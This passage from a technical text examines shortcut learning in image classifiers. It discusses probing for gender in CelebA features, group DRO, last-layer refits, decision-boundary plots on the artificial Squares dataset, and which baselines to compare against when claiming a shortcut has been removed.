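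In their simulations with larger λ, by contrast, errors on the exceptions shrink the shortcut's weights, the core feature overtakes it, and the network eventually classifies both kinds of example perfectly. The network still retains the shortcut, with some neurons carrying the core feature and others the shortcut. A probe could presumably read the third input easily from these neurons, although flipping that input no longer changes any decision. Since the shortcut neurons still feed the output, flipping it probably still changes the logit, which an attribute swap would detect.

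*BiasFlow* applied probes to real networks. On CelebA, a group DRO model had 86.3% worst-group accuracy, and a probe recovered gender from its features 92.5% of the time. When the researchers froze those features and fitted a new last layer on the ordinary, biased training data, worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, about the same as the 40.0% they got from a standard model's features. Neither result shows that the original last layer used gender, but the second is a warning for anyone who plans to reuse the features for another classifier.

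They also tried a training penalty that pulls together the average features of men and women with the same hair colour. Combined with group DRO, it lowered the probe's accuracy to 72.2% and raised the new layer's worst-group accuracy to 64.1%. Always guessing "female" would be right almost 60% of the time at the training set's gender proportions, so 72.2% is closer to chance than it sounds.

The offset also affects the biased refit. Only 15% of the CelebA training set is blond, so a new last layer's threshold would favor "not blond" even if the layer gave gender no weight. With a core strength of 1.2, the rough estimate for Seo and Han's CelebA model, such a layer would classify only about 68% of blond people correctly when fitted for average accuracy. The 64.1% may therefore be close to the highest this test allows. Balancing the classes when fitting the new layer would make the result easier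 to interpret.

A model may still use the shortcut even if a probe fails to find it. A linear probe can miss an attribute that a nonlinear one would find, and making the average representations of two groups equal leaves other differences between them.

### Plotting the decision boundary

When two numbers describe every input, one can draw the decision boundary and see the offset and the reliance separately. For a core feature c and a spurious feature s, the average logit is αc + βs + b, so the boundary is the line

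c = −(βs + b) / α

Changing b slides the decision boundary sideways, while changing β tilts it. If c is on the horizontal axis, a model that doesn't use the shortcut has a vertical boundary.

Delzer and Bender did this with Squares, a set of artificial images of a red square. The square's brightness determines the class, and the background's brightness matches the class in 98% of the training images. They generated images over a grid of square and background brightness and plotted the network's logit for each. The uncorrected network's boundary was almost horizontal, so the network responded to the background and hardly at all to the square. The table gives test results, in percent, for this network and four correction methods.

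| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Mean of group accuracies | Boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected | 1.8 | 51.1 | almost horizontal |
| Last-layer refit | 4.8 | 52.1 | virtually unchanged |
| Group DRO | 50.3 | 61.3 | irregular |
| Projection | 37.3 | 78.6 | closer to vertical |
| Generated counterexamples | 88.3 | 94.5 | close to vertical |

The projection method estimates the direction in which the background changes the network's internal features and removes that direction from them. The last method generates altered images that flip the network's decision, uses an unbiased model to find those whose true class hasn't changed, and adds them to the training data.

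Group DRO, which Delzer and Bender applied to the already trained network, has a higher worst-group accuracy than projection but a worse boundary. It correctly classifies about half of the examples in the rare groups, which is what random guessing would achieve in any group, and it loses accuracy on the common groups. Projection corrected much of the boundary with no loss on the common groups, which is consistent with its much higher mean accuracy.

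They also made a version of Squares with a single rare group, where the refit raised worst-group accuracy from 12.0% to 50.0% but the mean of the group accuracies only from 68.1% to 73.9%. The plot shows the boundary moving slightly towards the ideal and some new errors in the common groups. A threshold change could produce much of that pattern.

Such plots are rarely possible outside artificial data, because two numbers can't describe a face or a comment. These plots also show only one trained network per dataset. On real images, a rough equivalent would be to plot the logit against the strength of an edited attribute, though this would have all the difficulties of image editing.

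### The baseline to beat

A paper that claims to have removed a shortcut should compare its method with a standard model trained on balanced classes, with its threshold tuned on the same validation data. Balancing the classes can improve the weights as well as the offset, and tuning the threshold for worst-group accuracy then removes any remaining offset. The baseline should also get as many hyperparameter trials as the new method. If the method uses the attribute at test time, the baseline should have a separate threshold for each attribute value.

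This baseline is hard to beat on CelebA, where moving the threshold alone brought Seo and Han's standard model to 82.8%. It would probably have beaten the refit on the skin lesions. It would barely help on the version of Squares with two rare groups, because the classes are equally common and the model misclassifies rare groups on both sides of the boundary. The 88.3% reached on that version with generated counterexamples is therefore good evidence of a real change in the model.

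Tuning needs enough validation data. Delzer and Bender had only two validation images in each rare group on most datasets, and their model selection was very unreliable. On one CelebA variant, validation scores led them to apply the projection at the network's first layer, although applying it at the sixth gave the best test accuracy. A threshold chosen on two images would be just as unreliable.

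Evidence that a model relies less on the attribute must include both a higher worst-group accuracy than the standard model with the best threshold and a measured drop in how much the logit moves when the attribute flips. In the table, the model with the stronger core feature scores 93.3% on its worst group, nine points above that baseline, but its logit still moves by 2 when the attribute flips.
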